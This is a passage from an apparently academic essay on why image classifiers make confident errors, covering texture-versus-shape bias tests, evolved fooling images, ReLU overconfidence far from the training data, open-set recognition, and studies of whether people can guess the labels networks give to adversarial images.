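Kim and colleagues also object to using a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20% right, though the second is far better at using both. This is a fair warning about comparisons between networks, but it doesn't undermine the effect of training reported in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias*. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape's label for 11.7% of images and the texture's for 48.4%. After the combined changes to its training, it gave the shape's label for 38.3% and the texture's for 23.3%. Its shape answers more than tripled, so the rise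 in shape share didn't come only from getting worse at texture.

Their third objection is that scoring only a short list of categories can hide the network's top choice. If its top choice among all 1,000 classes is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without rabbits records "cat". Averaged over many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the shape's label came first for 20% of images on the short list but only 4% on the full list. The texture's label came first for 30% on the short list and 21% on the full list. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the combined shape and texture answers is 40% on the short list and 16% on the full one. The short list does distort the score, but here using the full list makes the preference for texture look stronger.

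REFINED-BIAS avoids mixing cues. Each of its 6,000 pictures presents either a shape or a texture. The ten shape classes include clocks and hourglasses, and the ten texture classes include strawberries and brain coral. Kim and colleagues find the correct class's rank in the network's full ranking and average 1/rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. They divide the texture average by the sum of the texture and shape averages. For ResNet-50 the result is 0.49, or no real preference, while the original images give 0.77.

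This is a good measure of how well a network can use each cue alone, but a weaker measure of preference, because no picture puts the two cues in conflict and the cues come from different classes. If Kim and colleagues had selected ten easier shapes, the 0.49 would have been lower for the same network.

The case for the benchmark rests partly on its results matching expectations about different training methods, but not all of these expectations are secure. One is that adversarial training shouldn't affect the balance between shape and texture. The benchmark finds no significant effect, while tests with the original images indicate a clear shift towards shape. But adversarial training makes networks stop using faint patterns that are easy to reverse, so some loss of sensitivity to fine texture would not be surprising.

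### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* replaces the forced choice with a measure of how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is missing. It uses 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and four altered versions of each.

The researchers cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, the overall outline. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to keep edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test, each seeing only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on each version as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

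| Tested | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

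The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but lost nearly three quarters of it when the images were cut into a 6 by 6 grid and the squares were shuffled. Each square is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to show plenty of fur or elephant skin, so a network that relied on texture alone should still have classified the shuffled images well. This is the best evidence that ResNet-50 relies on local shape.

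Newer training methods greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, and CLIP came very close to human performance. But the improvement isn't general, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24.0% of its accuracy when the small squares were shuffled. Some modern training also cuts out or mixes parts of pictures. The paper acknowledges that networks trained this way may do better partly because they are used to such damage.

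The evidence that ResNet-50 doesn't rely much on texture is weaker, because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling the small squares left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removes more shape than smoothing removes texture. Gaussian blur removed more texture, leaving 35%, but it also left only 66% of the shape, so it doesn't give a clean comparison either. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet.

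The conflict with the 2018 result comes partly from different definitions of texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a neck and a base. In the suppression experiment, such small forms count as local shape, and "texture" means only fine, repetitive surface detail. A network that responds to bottle necks would be using texture by the first definition and local shape by the second. Both experiments indicate that these networks rely less on the overall outline than on smaller details.

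Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested global shape more directly, with artificial pictures. In *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, they trained networks to tell a closed square outline from one with a single flipped pixel, both hidden in black-and-white static. Accuracy fell to chance once the images passed a certain size, and larger networks or training sets only raised that size. Vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, failed at smaller sizes than convolutional networks did. However, finding one wrong pixel in static is very different from recognising a cat's outline, so the result is weak evidence about errors on photographs.

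### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The suppression method doesn't need style transfer or familiar objects, so the researchers also applied it to five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images. They used ResNet-50 throughout and rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the level expected from guessing and 1 was the level on unaltered images.

On photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance the most, while reducing texture or removing colour had little effect. The medical networks varied more, but most depended heavily on colour, which can help to identify blood cells or skin conditions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. On satellite images, reducing texture hurt performance badly on all five collections, and removing colour also hurt it. Shape mattered less than it did for photographs, as expected when classes include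 fields and residential areas, which have no characteristic outline.

An explanation of errors on photographs may therefore be wrong for other kinds of images, even when the network has the same design. If a network mislabels a skin lesion, an unusual colour is a more likely cause than an unusual outline. One would still have to test that network, because the medical image collections differed considerably from one another.

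### Why preference under conflict differs from reliance

A network prefers a cue if it follows that cue when another conflicts with it, and relies on a cue if it performs worse when that cue is removed. A network can prefer a cue without relying on it at all. For example, the two-cue classifier, which gives texture five times the weight of shape, follows texture whenever the two conflict but still labels an untextured outline of a cat correctly.

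Conversely, a classifier that depends mainly on shape can favor texture in a cue-conflict test because the texture covers more of the image than it would in an ordinary photograph. Suppose a classifier adds up texture evidence from the whole picture, and objects fill a quarter of a typical photograph. For an ordinary cat, shape contributes 3 to the score for "cat" and texture contributes 1. In a cue-conflict image, elephant skin also covers the background, so texture contributes −4 instead of 1. The score is 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier answers "elephant".

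The right measure depends on the error. Explaining why ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "elephant" requires knowing how it weights shape and texture when they disagree, which a suppression test doesn't measure. Reliance is more useful for predicting how often the model will fail on blurred photographs.

The two kinds of test sometimes agree. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary image classifier partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks out edges. Compared with an ordinary classifier, the new one gave more shape answers on cue-conflict images and lost accuracy faster when the researchers shuffled squares of the picture. They still describe convolutional networks in general as preferring texture, but they use both tests because they accept that preferring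 a cue when shape and texture conflict doesn't establish reliance on it.

### Shape information in networks that prefer texture

A network might label an image by its texture because its earlier layers lose information about shape, or because its last layer gives that information too little weight. Researchers have tried to determine which explanation is correct by decoding shape from the network's activations.

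In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze a ResNet-50 that had been trained only to label ImageNet photographs. They then trained a small three-layer network, called a read-out, to mark which pixels belonged to an object, using only the frozen network's final activations. To score it, they divided the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two covered, then averaged the results for object and background. The read-out scored 79.8 out of 100, compared with 82.2 when they trained the whole network for the task. The frozen network had therefore kept nearly all the information about outlines that this design could provide.

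However, the same read-out scored 58.0 on a baseline ResNet-50 with random weights. Untrained activations are enough to mark outlines fairly well, partly because a three-layer read-out can itself learn some of the processing needed to find them. Naming the category of each pixel is a more demanding test. The frozen network scored 61.6 on it, compared with 6.0 for random weights and 68.1 when the whole network was trained on the task.

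A network can also have information about an object's outline, and so its location, before it has information about the object's category. With a simpler read-out of one layer, the score for outlines was 70.8 at the second-to-last stage of the network and 70.6 at the last, while the score for categories rose from 33.9 to 50.9.

Islam and colleagues also estimated how much of the last stage responds to each cue. They compared activations for pairs of pictures with the same shape but different textures, and for pairs with the same texture but different shapes. A unit whose activations correlate strongly across same-shape pairs counts towards shape. By this method, 349 of the 2,048 units encode shape, 692 encode texture, and the rest are assigned to neither. Training on repainted photographs changed the figures to 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The formula divides up the layer according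 to total correlations, so these numbers are better read as proportions than as a count of specialised units.

The labels "shape unit" and "texture unit" may also be misleading. When Islam and colleagues kept only the units most specific to one cue, the ordinary network's texture units gave better outlines than its shape units. Texture units evidently carry a good deal of information about object boundaries.

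Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated the pictures for *What shapes feature representations?* themselves, which gave them more control over the features. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained each network to name one of these properties, then tried to decode all three from its activations, using one weighted sum for each possible answer. Training made the named property easier to decode and the other two harder, but those two could still be decoded well above chance.

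The networks relied more on shape than texture when both predicted the label equally well, and more on colour than shape when those two did. In each case, they relied more on the property that was easier to decode from the network before training. These textures are much simpler than fur, so the order may differ for photographs. But the result resembles the two-cue example, in which the stronger signal had an advantage from the start of training. Some features could be decoded even from untrained networks, which is another reason not to treat successful decoding as a sign that a network has learned to use a feature.

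### How a network can hold the right answer and give the wrong one

Suppose that a layer has two units with activations s + t and s − t, where s is the shape value and t the texture value. The last layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −2, and adds the results:

3(s + t) − 2(s − t) = s + 5t

This is the score of the two-cue classifier, which confidently labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant". For that picture, s is 1 and t is −1, so the activations are 0 and 2. A decoder that averages the two activations still gets 1, the correct value for a cat's shape. The shape information is accurate and easy to decode, and no unit is damaged, so the error comes from the weights in the last layer.

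Whether real networks fail in this way depends on whether the shape can still be decoded from the pictures they get wrong. Good decoding from ordinary photographs doesn't show that it can be decoded from those pictures. When Islam and colleagues tested their read-outs on pictures with replaced textures, the ordinary network's score fell to 45.7 for outlines and 8.5 for categories. A network trained on repainted photographs scored 60.3 for outlines and 26.4 for categories.

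*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a more favourable result, with more shape information extracted from a network's later layers than the network's own labels reflected. According to Islam and colleagues, this result was obtained by training a decoder to predict the shape labels of stylised images. Islam and colleagues trained their own read-outs on ordinary photographs, which may explain why those read-outs failed when the textures changed.

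The two findings are compatible if replacing the texture moves the shape information to a different part of the activations. A decoder trained on altered pictures can find it there, but one trained only on ordinary photographs can't. A classifier's last layer is also trained only on ordinary photographs. It may therefore be wrong to call the shape information "ignored", because the last layer might use it on ordinary photographs but fail to find it on altered ones.

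### What this means for the competing explanations

If accurate shape information is present, the network registered the cat's shape. Some later state may still falsely represent the whole animal as an elephant, but then other late states should fit that content, and a decoder should find something like an elephant's shape in them. Decoding the cat's shape from the later layers counts against this explanation, at least for the layers that researchers have tested. Islam and colleagues also found that on pictures with replaced textures, category read-outs often put several unrelated labels on different parts of one object. That looks more like conflicting evidence than a single false belief about the animal, although a read-out working on unfamiliar pictures could produce the same result.

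A defender of content can instead say that the network represents both the shape and the texture correctly, which would make the error what Baker and colleagues call misuse. An opponent can give the same explanation just by replacing "represents" with "tracks". Both accounts predict that the label will change with the texture, and both can explain why training on repainted photographs reverses the preference. The opponent can say that training changed the correlations, while a defender who accepts a theory like Shea's can say that it changed what the states are for.

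The two sides differ over shape information that a decoder can read but the network never uses. On Shea's theory, the network wouldn't represent the shape, because the unused information doesn't help it perform its task. It would therefore be wrong to say that the network "knew" the picture showed a cat. Someone who requires only that information be usable would say that it did know. The suppression experiment shows that ResNet-50 needs local shape to label ordinary photographs. On Shea's theory, then, states that carry local shape could have content and still be outweighed in a cue-conflict image. The case is weaker for the overall outline, since shuffling large squares did much less harm.

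The disagreement over definitions also supports the view that a network's states may represent properties nobody has named. A unit that responds to a curved edge with fur on one side would count as evidence for shape in one experiment and for texture in another. If the network represents such properties, "the cat's shape" and "the elephant's texture" may both be poor descriptions of what it registered.

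None of these experiments changes the shape information inside a network while keeping the image the same, so they can't show whether stronger shape information would have corrected the label. Islam and colleagues did remove units, but they measured the effect on their read-outs, not on the network's own output. The experiments also provide little evidence about near-total confidence. Most record only the top label, and the suppression experiment counts a label as correct only if its probability is above 50%.

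## Why inputs unlike the training data receive confident labels

A cue-conflict image contains an elephant's skin or a cat's outline, but the images that Nguyen and colleagues produced were not pictures of anything. Networks still labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence. Anyone who explains these errors by features has to identify what a network could be responding to in such an image, and anyone who explains them by content has to explain why a state should represent a lion when the input is visual static.

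### How to evolve a confident error

Nguyen and colleagues kept one image for each class. They repeatedly picked one at random, changed it slightly and ran it through the network. If the new image got a higher confidence for any class than the image held for that class, the new image replaced it. In one version, they changed pixels individually, starting from random values, so the results look like television static. In the other, a small separate network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

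A network that read handwritten digits was easy to fool. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images of both kinds that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The static labelled "lion" was therefore one of the best results of a long search, and AlexNet did not label most static so confidently.

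Evolution is a weak search method because it tries changes blindly. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the changes instead and easily turned noise into confidently labelled images. This worked even for CLIP, so the problem isn't limited to networks as old as AlexNet.

Many of the patterned images contain something typical of their class. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the white "baseball" has red lines like stitches, and the "remote control" has rows of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from others, not all the features its members normally have. When they removed some of the repeated elements from an image, the network's confidence often fell a little. Extra copies of a fox's ears could therefore make these networks more confident that an image showed a fox, even though it looked nothing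 like one.

They also added a class for fooling images and retrained the digit network with it. The retrained network recognised the old fooling images, but the evolutionary algorithm soon produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

### Confidence from scale alone

The stitching on the "baseball" gives some support for the network's label, but a network can reach near-total confidence without any such feature. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, turns negative totals into zero and passes on other totals unchanged. As long as the same ReLUs stay at zero as the input changes, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

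The number of units is finite, so there are finitely many patterns of units at zero, and these divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Suppose we multiply every value in an input x by a number α and keep increasing α. The input then moves along a straight line. The regions have no dents, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again, and after some number of crossings the input must stay in one region for good. From then on:

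logit of class k = α × sₖ + cₖ

Here sₖ and cₖ no longer change as α grows. If "lion" has the largest s, its lead over any other class grows in proportion to α. If there are only two classes, with equal constants, and "lion" leads by 1, its confidence is 73%. Making the input ten times as large raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs (or a close variant), convolutions, shortcut connections between layers, and the usual kinds of pooling. It requires that no two classes have exactly the same weights within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold for a normally trained network. It applies to all starting inputs except the few for which two classes tie for the largest s. It doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another.

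Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. Dividing the logits by 2 halves the lead, but doubling α again restores it. A radial basis function network can prevent it, because each unit's activation depends on how close the input is to a stored training example. Far from all the examples, every activation is near zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets about the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to prevent the effect in ReLU networks by adding an extra class whose probability overtakes those of the original classes as the input moves away from the data.

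In the proof, the label depends on which class's weights happen to line up best with the input, and the confidence depends on the input's size. This explanation is complete without any reference to representational content, meaning what is in the picture, or even to a correlation between features and labels in training. Like the explanation of adversarial bugs, it relies on the arithmetic of a particular network instead of misleading evidence in the photographs.

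But as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. They measured how much random noise had to be scaled up before a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results. At a factor of 8.1, cutting the values back would set about 88% of the values in a random image to the maximum, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered specks. The theorem doesn't imply the confidence that these particular networks had in such pictures.

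Their measurements on valid images are more relevant to ordinary use. They blurred random noise slightly and stretched its contrast, then adjusted each pixel value by up to 30% of its range to raise the network's confidence. The table gives average confidence.

| Trained on | Ordinary test images | Noise | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
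| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Confidence was lower on noise than on real images, but still far above the 10% or 1% that a network would give if it assigned every class the same probability.

Training can correct much of this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise. This reduced its confidence on noise to 10% but left its confidence on adjusted noise at 98.5%. When they trained it on adjusted noise as well, its confidence on adjusted noise fell to 11.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. This training also reduced the network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, from 80.0% to 26.3%. But it made little difference on photographs of classrooms, where average confidence was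 74.5% with the training and 73.8% without it. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images are closer in structure to the training images.

### Drifting towards a cautious constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's confidence more often falls than rises as inputs become less like the training data. Its outputs tend to drift towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer the network could give if it had to ignore its input.

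For a classifier, that constant answer is the share of each class in the training labels. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each, which is as cautious as possible, but with unequal classes it can be confident. If 99% of the training scans were healthy, a network whose output drifted all the way to the constant would label any strange scan "healthy" with 99% confidence.

Kang and colleagues tested several network designs on eight datasets, mostly of images. The strange inputs included noisy photographs, sketches and artworks of ImageNet objects. To measure how strange a set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training images. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. Networks trained to predict a number and a margin of error gave larger margins for stranger inputs, so the outputs weren't simply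 shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the sizes of activations. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the activations of training images lie. Activations from inputs unlike the training data lie partly outside those directions, so the next layer passes on less of them, and this reduction accumulates from layer to layer. Near the output, the input has little influence, and the network's output comes mostly from its biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the class frequencies.

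The drift is compatible with the theorem because the drift concerns an input's direction and the theorem concerns its size. For example, in a network with two equally common classes, the top class's lead might equal the input's size multiplied by how well its direction matches the weights. An ordinary photograph with size 1 and match 6 then has a lead of 6, which gives 99.8% confidence. A sketch of the same size with a match of 0.5 has a lead of 0.5, which gives 62%. Making the sketch 20 times as large would raise its lead to 10 and its confidence to 99.995%. Real sketches don't become that large because pixel values are limited, so the drift matters more than the theorem in practice.

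Searching for an input that matches the weights unusually well can also produce a large lead, without increasing the size. An image with size 1 and match 8 gets 99.97% confidence, more than the ordinary photograph. Evolution and adversarial attacks both search this way. Kang and colleagues found that adversarially altered digits were an exception to the drift. The network's outputs for them were further from the constant than its outputs for ordinary digits, and their activations were larger in every layer. They suggest that the attack aligned the activations with the weights.

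The drift is in the average, so many individual errors can still be confident. A few images labelled with 99% confidence would hardly affect the average for a large set of sketches. The drift can also end far from the constant, as the 82.5% confidence in noise shows. And a network can become more overconfident even as its confidence falls. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 40% while its average confidence falls from 95% to 70%, its confidence goes from matching its accuracy to exceeding it by 30 percentage points.

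An ordinary classifier must also give a label however uncertain it is. Kang and colleagues compared such a classifier with a network trained to predict rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for giving no label. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that predicts average rewards for unfamiliar images will give no label. The reward-predicting network withheld labels more often as images became less like the training data, while the ordinary classifier always gave one because its training never rewarded withholding a label.

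### Familiar features in unfamiliar things

Open-set recognition means recognising when a picture shows none of the trained classes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a common approach that gives each picture a familiarity score, often just the highest softmax probability, and treats pictures with low scores as new. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that such methods detect the absence of familiar features rather than anything new in the picture.

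Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs has units that respond to fur, ears and whiskers. A picture of an octopus activates few of them, so its score is low and the method correctly treats it as new. A raccoon has all three features, so it may well get a high score and a confident "cat" label. Adding a tentacle to a photograph of a cat hardly changes the score, because no training photograph had tentacles and so training did not push the network to develop a unit for them.

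This fits the shrinking activations that Kang and colleagues measured and explains why some strange inputs don't get low scores. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse new categories with similar trained ones at high confidence. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that familiarity is a poor guide when familiar features surround the abnormal part of a picture, and proposes a separate score for novelty. Evolved images would be expected to score high, since the search selected them for features that distinguish a class. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting labels with low softmax probabilities helped somewhat with unknown objects but didn't solve the problem of fooling images.

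*GHOST*, a 2025 paper on open-set recognition, shows that average performance can conceal dramatic differences between classes. Its method models the usual activations of each class separately and rescales the logits to reduce the effect of activation size. The differences could arise because some classes share more features with unfamiliar things than others do, but the variation alone doesn't establish that cause.

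The hypothesis might also account for an exception that Kang and colleagues could not fully explain. They trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the photographs, the network's activations shrank and its estimates drifted towards the constant, as expected. When they added impulse noise, which scatters wrong values over individual pixels, the activations grew and the estimates rose. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added a feature that the network had learned to detect, even though the images looked strange to a person.

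As with the husky in snow, the error about the faces can be explained by what a state represents or by what it tracks. On the tracking explanation, a state that correlates with uneven texture responded to uneven texture. On Shea's theory, that state misrepresented the faces as old if its role was to help estimate age. Misrepresentation is a poor description, however, of errors that occur because the network has no state for something new, such as the tentacle. No state has the role of registering tentacles, so none is false about them, and the network may be right about every feature it does register.

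### Whether people can guess the labels

Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but had not tested this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told volunteers that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label. In the simplest task, 200 people saw 48 of the patterned images and chose between the network's label and a random label from another image. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

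Colour alone might account for that, since someone who sees an orange blob will prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone therefore asked people to choose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". In a harder task, people chose from all 48 labels. Another group saw the same images and labels but answered "What is this?" instead of guessing the machine's label. The results were almost the same for both questions.

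Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of people who matched the network's labels more often than chance, which was 88% in the task with 48 labels. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that matching the network on 2 of the 48 images was enough to count as better than chance. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted too. None of the 335 people in the two versions of the task matched the network on half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

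| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's first or second label | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
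| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The result for photographs with a patch is less surprising than it seems, because the altered patch sometimes resembles a small picture of the target class. In the task with 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. A few others were easy because they looked like the object named by their label, such as the image labeled "chainlink fence".

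### How the choice of images and labels changes the answer

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments. They first showed people ten of the patterned images, with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the wrong labels also fitted something visible in the image, this fell to 28.5%. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With all thousand classes available, the network gave its own label more than 99% confidence.

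They then varied the images. A separate group of 100 people had chosen, from five evolved images for each class, the one that looked most like the class and the one that looked least like it. The network was equally confident in both sets, but when the alternative labels were random, people's agreement with the network was well above 25% for the first set and below 25% for the second.

Agreement also depended on the type of image. With ten labels to choose from, people agreed with the network on about 26% of the images made to fool ImageNet classifiers, but on close to 10%, the chance level, of those made to fool digit classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues also made new images of static that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently, and asked people which of three such images matched a given class. Agreement was at chance, and no single image did significantly better.

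Finally, they chose 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, because people might more easily guess the labels of images that fool many networks if people and networks shared ways of processing them. Agreement was about the same as in the volcano experiment, well above chance when the alternative labels were random and slightly below chance when they were competing labels.

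The journal published Dujmović and colleagues' paper with Firestone's review of an earlier draft. In it, he replied that he and Zhou had claimed only that people do better than they would if the images were totally unrecognisable. The recalculated averages confirm this, and even a small advantage is enough to refute the view that people can't recognise the images at all. He also objected that researchers who pick competing labels by eye are likely to find labels that other people will pick too. Both points are fair, and they leave little disagreement about the data. People often see something in the patterned images that fits the network's label, but they rarely see enough to single that label out.

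Firestone accepted that agreement on the new static was at chance, but thought this might be because people's eyesight isn't sharp enough to pick up what the networks use. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason, since one algorithm produced both images that people could guess and images they couldn't. Their answer works for the patterned images but is weaker for the static, which may well contain detail too fine for people to notice.

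### What agreement could show about content

To explain an error by saying that the network tracks a feature, researchers must be able to identify that feature without consulting the network's label. Human guesses can help them do this. If people who don't know the label point to strings in the images that a network labels "guitar", researchers can remove the strings and see whether the label changes. Nguyen and colleagues did a rough version of this test by removing repeated elements.

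Agreement between people's and networks' labels is weaker evidence that they represent the same thing. Someone who chooses "volcano" for an orange curve may correctly see an orange curve and choose the label that fits it best, without thinking she is looking at a volcano. Firestone thinks this may describe the networks too. If so, a network's internal states could be accurate, and the error would arise only because the network has to choose from a fixed list.

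This comparison leaves out confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's choices might also look highly confident if one treated them as votes and applied a softmax, which exaggerates small leads. That could work for images that clearly favour one label, but not where people divide almost evenly among four labels, because there is hardly any lead to exaggerate. So even when a person and a network both choose "volcano", a feature that the person also finds in lighters and lamps is decisive for the network.

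Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object more generally, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, that a network can predict people's errors well while using quite different features. One system might choose "strawberry" because of the colour and the other because of the seeds. To find out, researchers would have to change the colour and the seeds separately and see whether people and the network change their answers together. Buckner also asks whether people who could recognise a network's features would use them to sort things into categories. Asking people "What is this?" didn't quite answer that question, because they still had to pick one of 48 labels.

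Low agreement between people and a network doesn't show that the network's states have no content. On Shea's theory, a state's content depends on what it does for the system and on the system's history, so it doesn't matter that people see no robin in static. Low agreement matters more for the narrower view that these states are about how things look to people. On that view, a network that confidently labels featureless static "robin" misrepresents how the static looks to people.

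Comparing networks is more informative than asking volunteers when the images are static that means nothing to people. Nguyen and colleagues found that some of their patterned images also fooled a second network with different starting weights or a different design, while others fooled only the network used to evolve them. If an image fools only one network, the error probably depends more on that network's own weights than on correlations in the training photographs, as with other adversarial examples.

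## Errors predicted, caused or removed through internal states

Changing a picture and recording the network's label can reveal which features the network relies on, but it doesn't show whether any of its internal states misrepresented the picture. Researchers can also keep the picture the same, read the network's internal states, switch off or strengthen some of them, and see what happens to the error.

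Suppose someone claims that a network mislabelled an altered picture of a panda because a unit that represents ears registered no ear. The claim helps to explain the error if it meets three conditions. First, it predicts errors that nobody has observed yet, such as which other pictures will lose the label "panda". Second, switching the unit back on restores "panda", as the unit's supposed content implies, rather than producing some other label. Third, the claim predicts these results better than a description that mentions only what the unit tracks and how it is wired. The third condition is the most important and the hardest to test.

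### Bird detectors that respond to other things

By 2017, several groups had reported that single units in the later layers of image classifiers detect objects or parts of objects. Dong, Su and colleagues checked this with adversarial examples in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017). They altered each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in ten ways to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once. Each alteration targeted one of the ten labels to which the three networks gave the lowest average probability.

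One study collected, for each unit in several networks, the 1% of real photographs and the 1% of adversarially altered ones that activated it most. The top real photographs for one unit in VGG-16 showed birds' heads. Its top altered photographs showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network had mislabelled as birds, while altered photographs of birds did not activate it strongly. Across the networks, the more specialised a unit was, the less its top altered photographs had in common with its top real ones, and the more closely the attack's target labels matched the unit's usual classes.

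Dong and colleagues conclude that these units don't detect objects and respond only to patches that help distinguish one class from another. This conclusion assumes that a real bird detector would not be active without a bird. On a theory like Shea's it could be, and its activity would then be a misrepresentation.

Critics of representational explanations have a simpler account. The attack raises the score for "bird", so units that contribute to that score will tend to become active whatever they represent, and anyone who knows the weights can predict this. The name "bird head" also came from people who looked at the photographs that activated the unit most strongly. The comparison used only the 1% of altered pictures that most activated the unit, so it doesn't show how often the unit responds wrongly overall.

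Another result from Dong and colleagues more directly supports opponents of representational explanations, because their method can be used to flag likely errors without identifying what any unit represents. They modelled the usual activations for each class and measured how unusual a picture's activations were for the label it received. In a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one real picture, the altered picture had the more unusual activations about 82% of the time for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18.

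They then retrained the networks to keep the activations for an altered picture close to those for the original. After this, the altered pictures that most strongly activated a unit showed much the same things as the photographs that most strongly activated it. VGG-16's accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 0.3% to 45.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. Retraining changes every weight, so this doesn't isolate the effect of any one state.

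Names for units became more useful after the retraining. In one example, a network labelled an altered photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, "moving van". One of the units that most influenced this label usually responded to birds. Such a response would be odd in a picture of a van, so it reveals the attack. This use of names is sound even though researchers supply them, because a name only has to describe what the unit reliably tracks.

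The 2019 article *Activation Atlas* gave an early example of predicting a new error from a network's internal states. It used the network's features to find an image patch that changed the label from one animal to another. The prediction is a real achievement, but it requires only that the patch conta feature that raises the score for the second animal. Someone who denies that internal states have representational content can accept that explanation.

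### Predicting confusions from the weights

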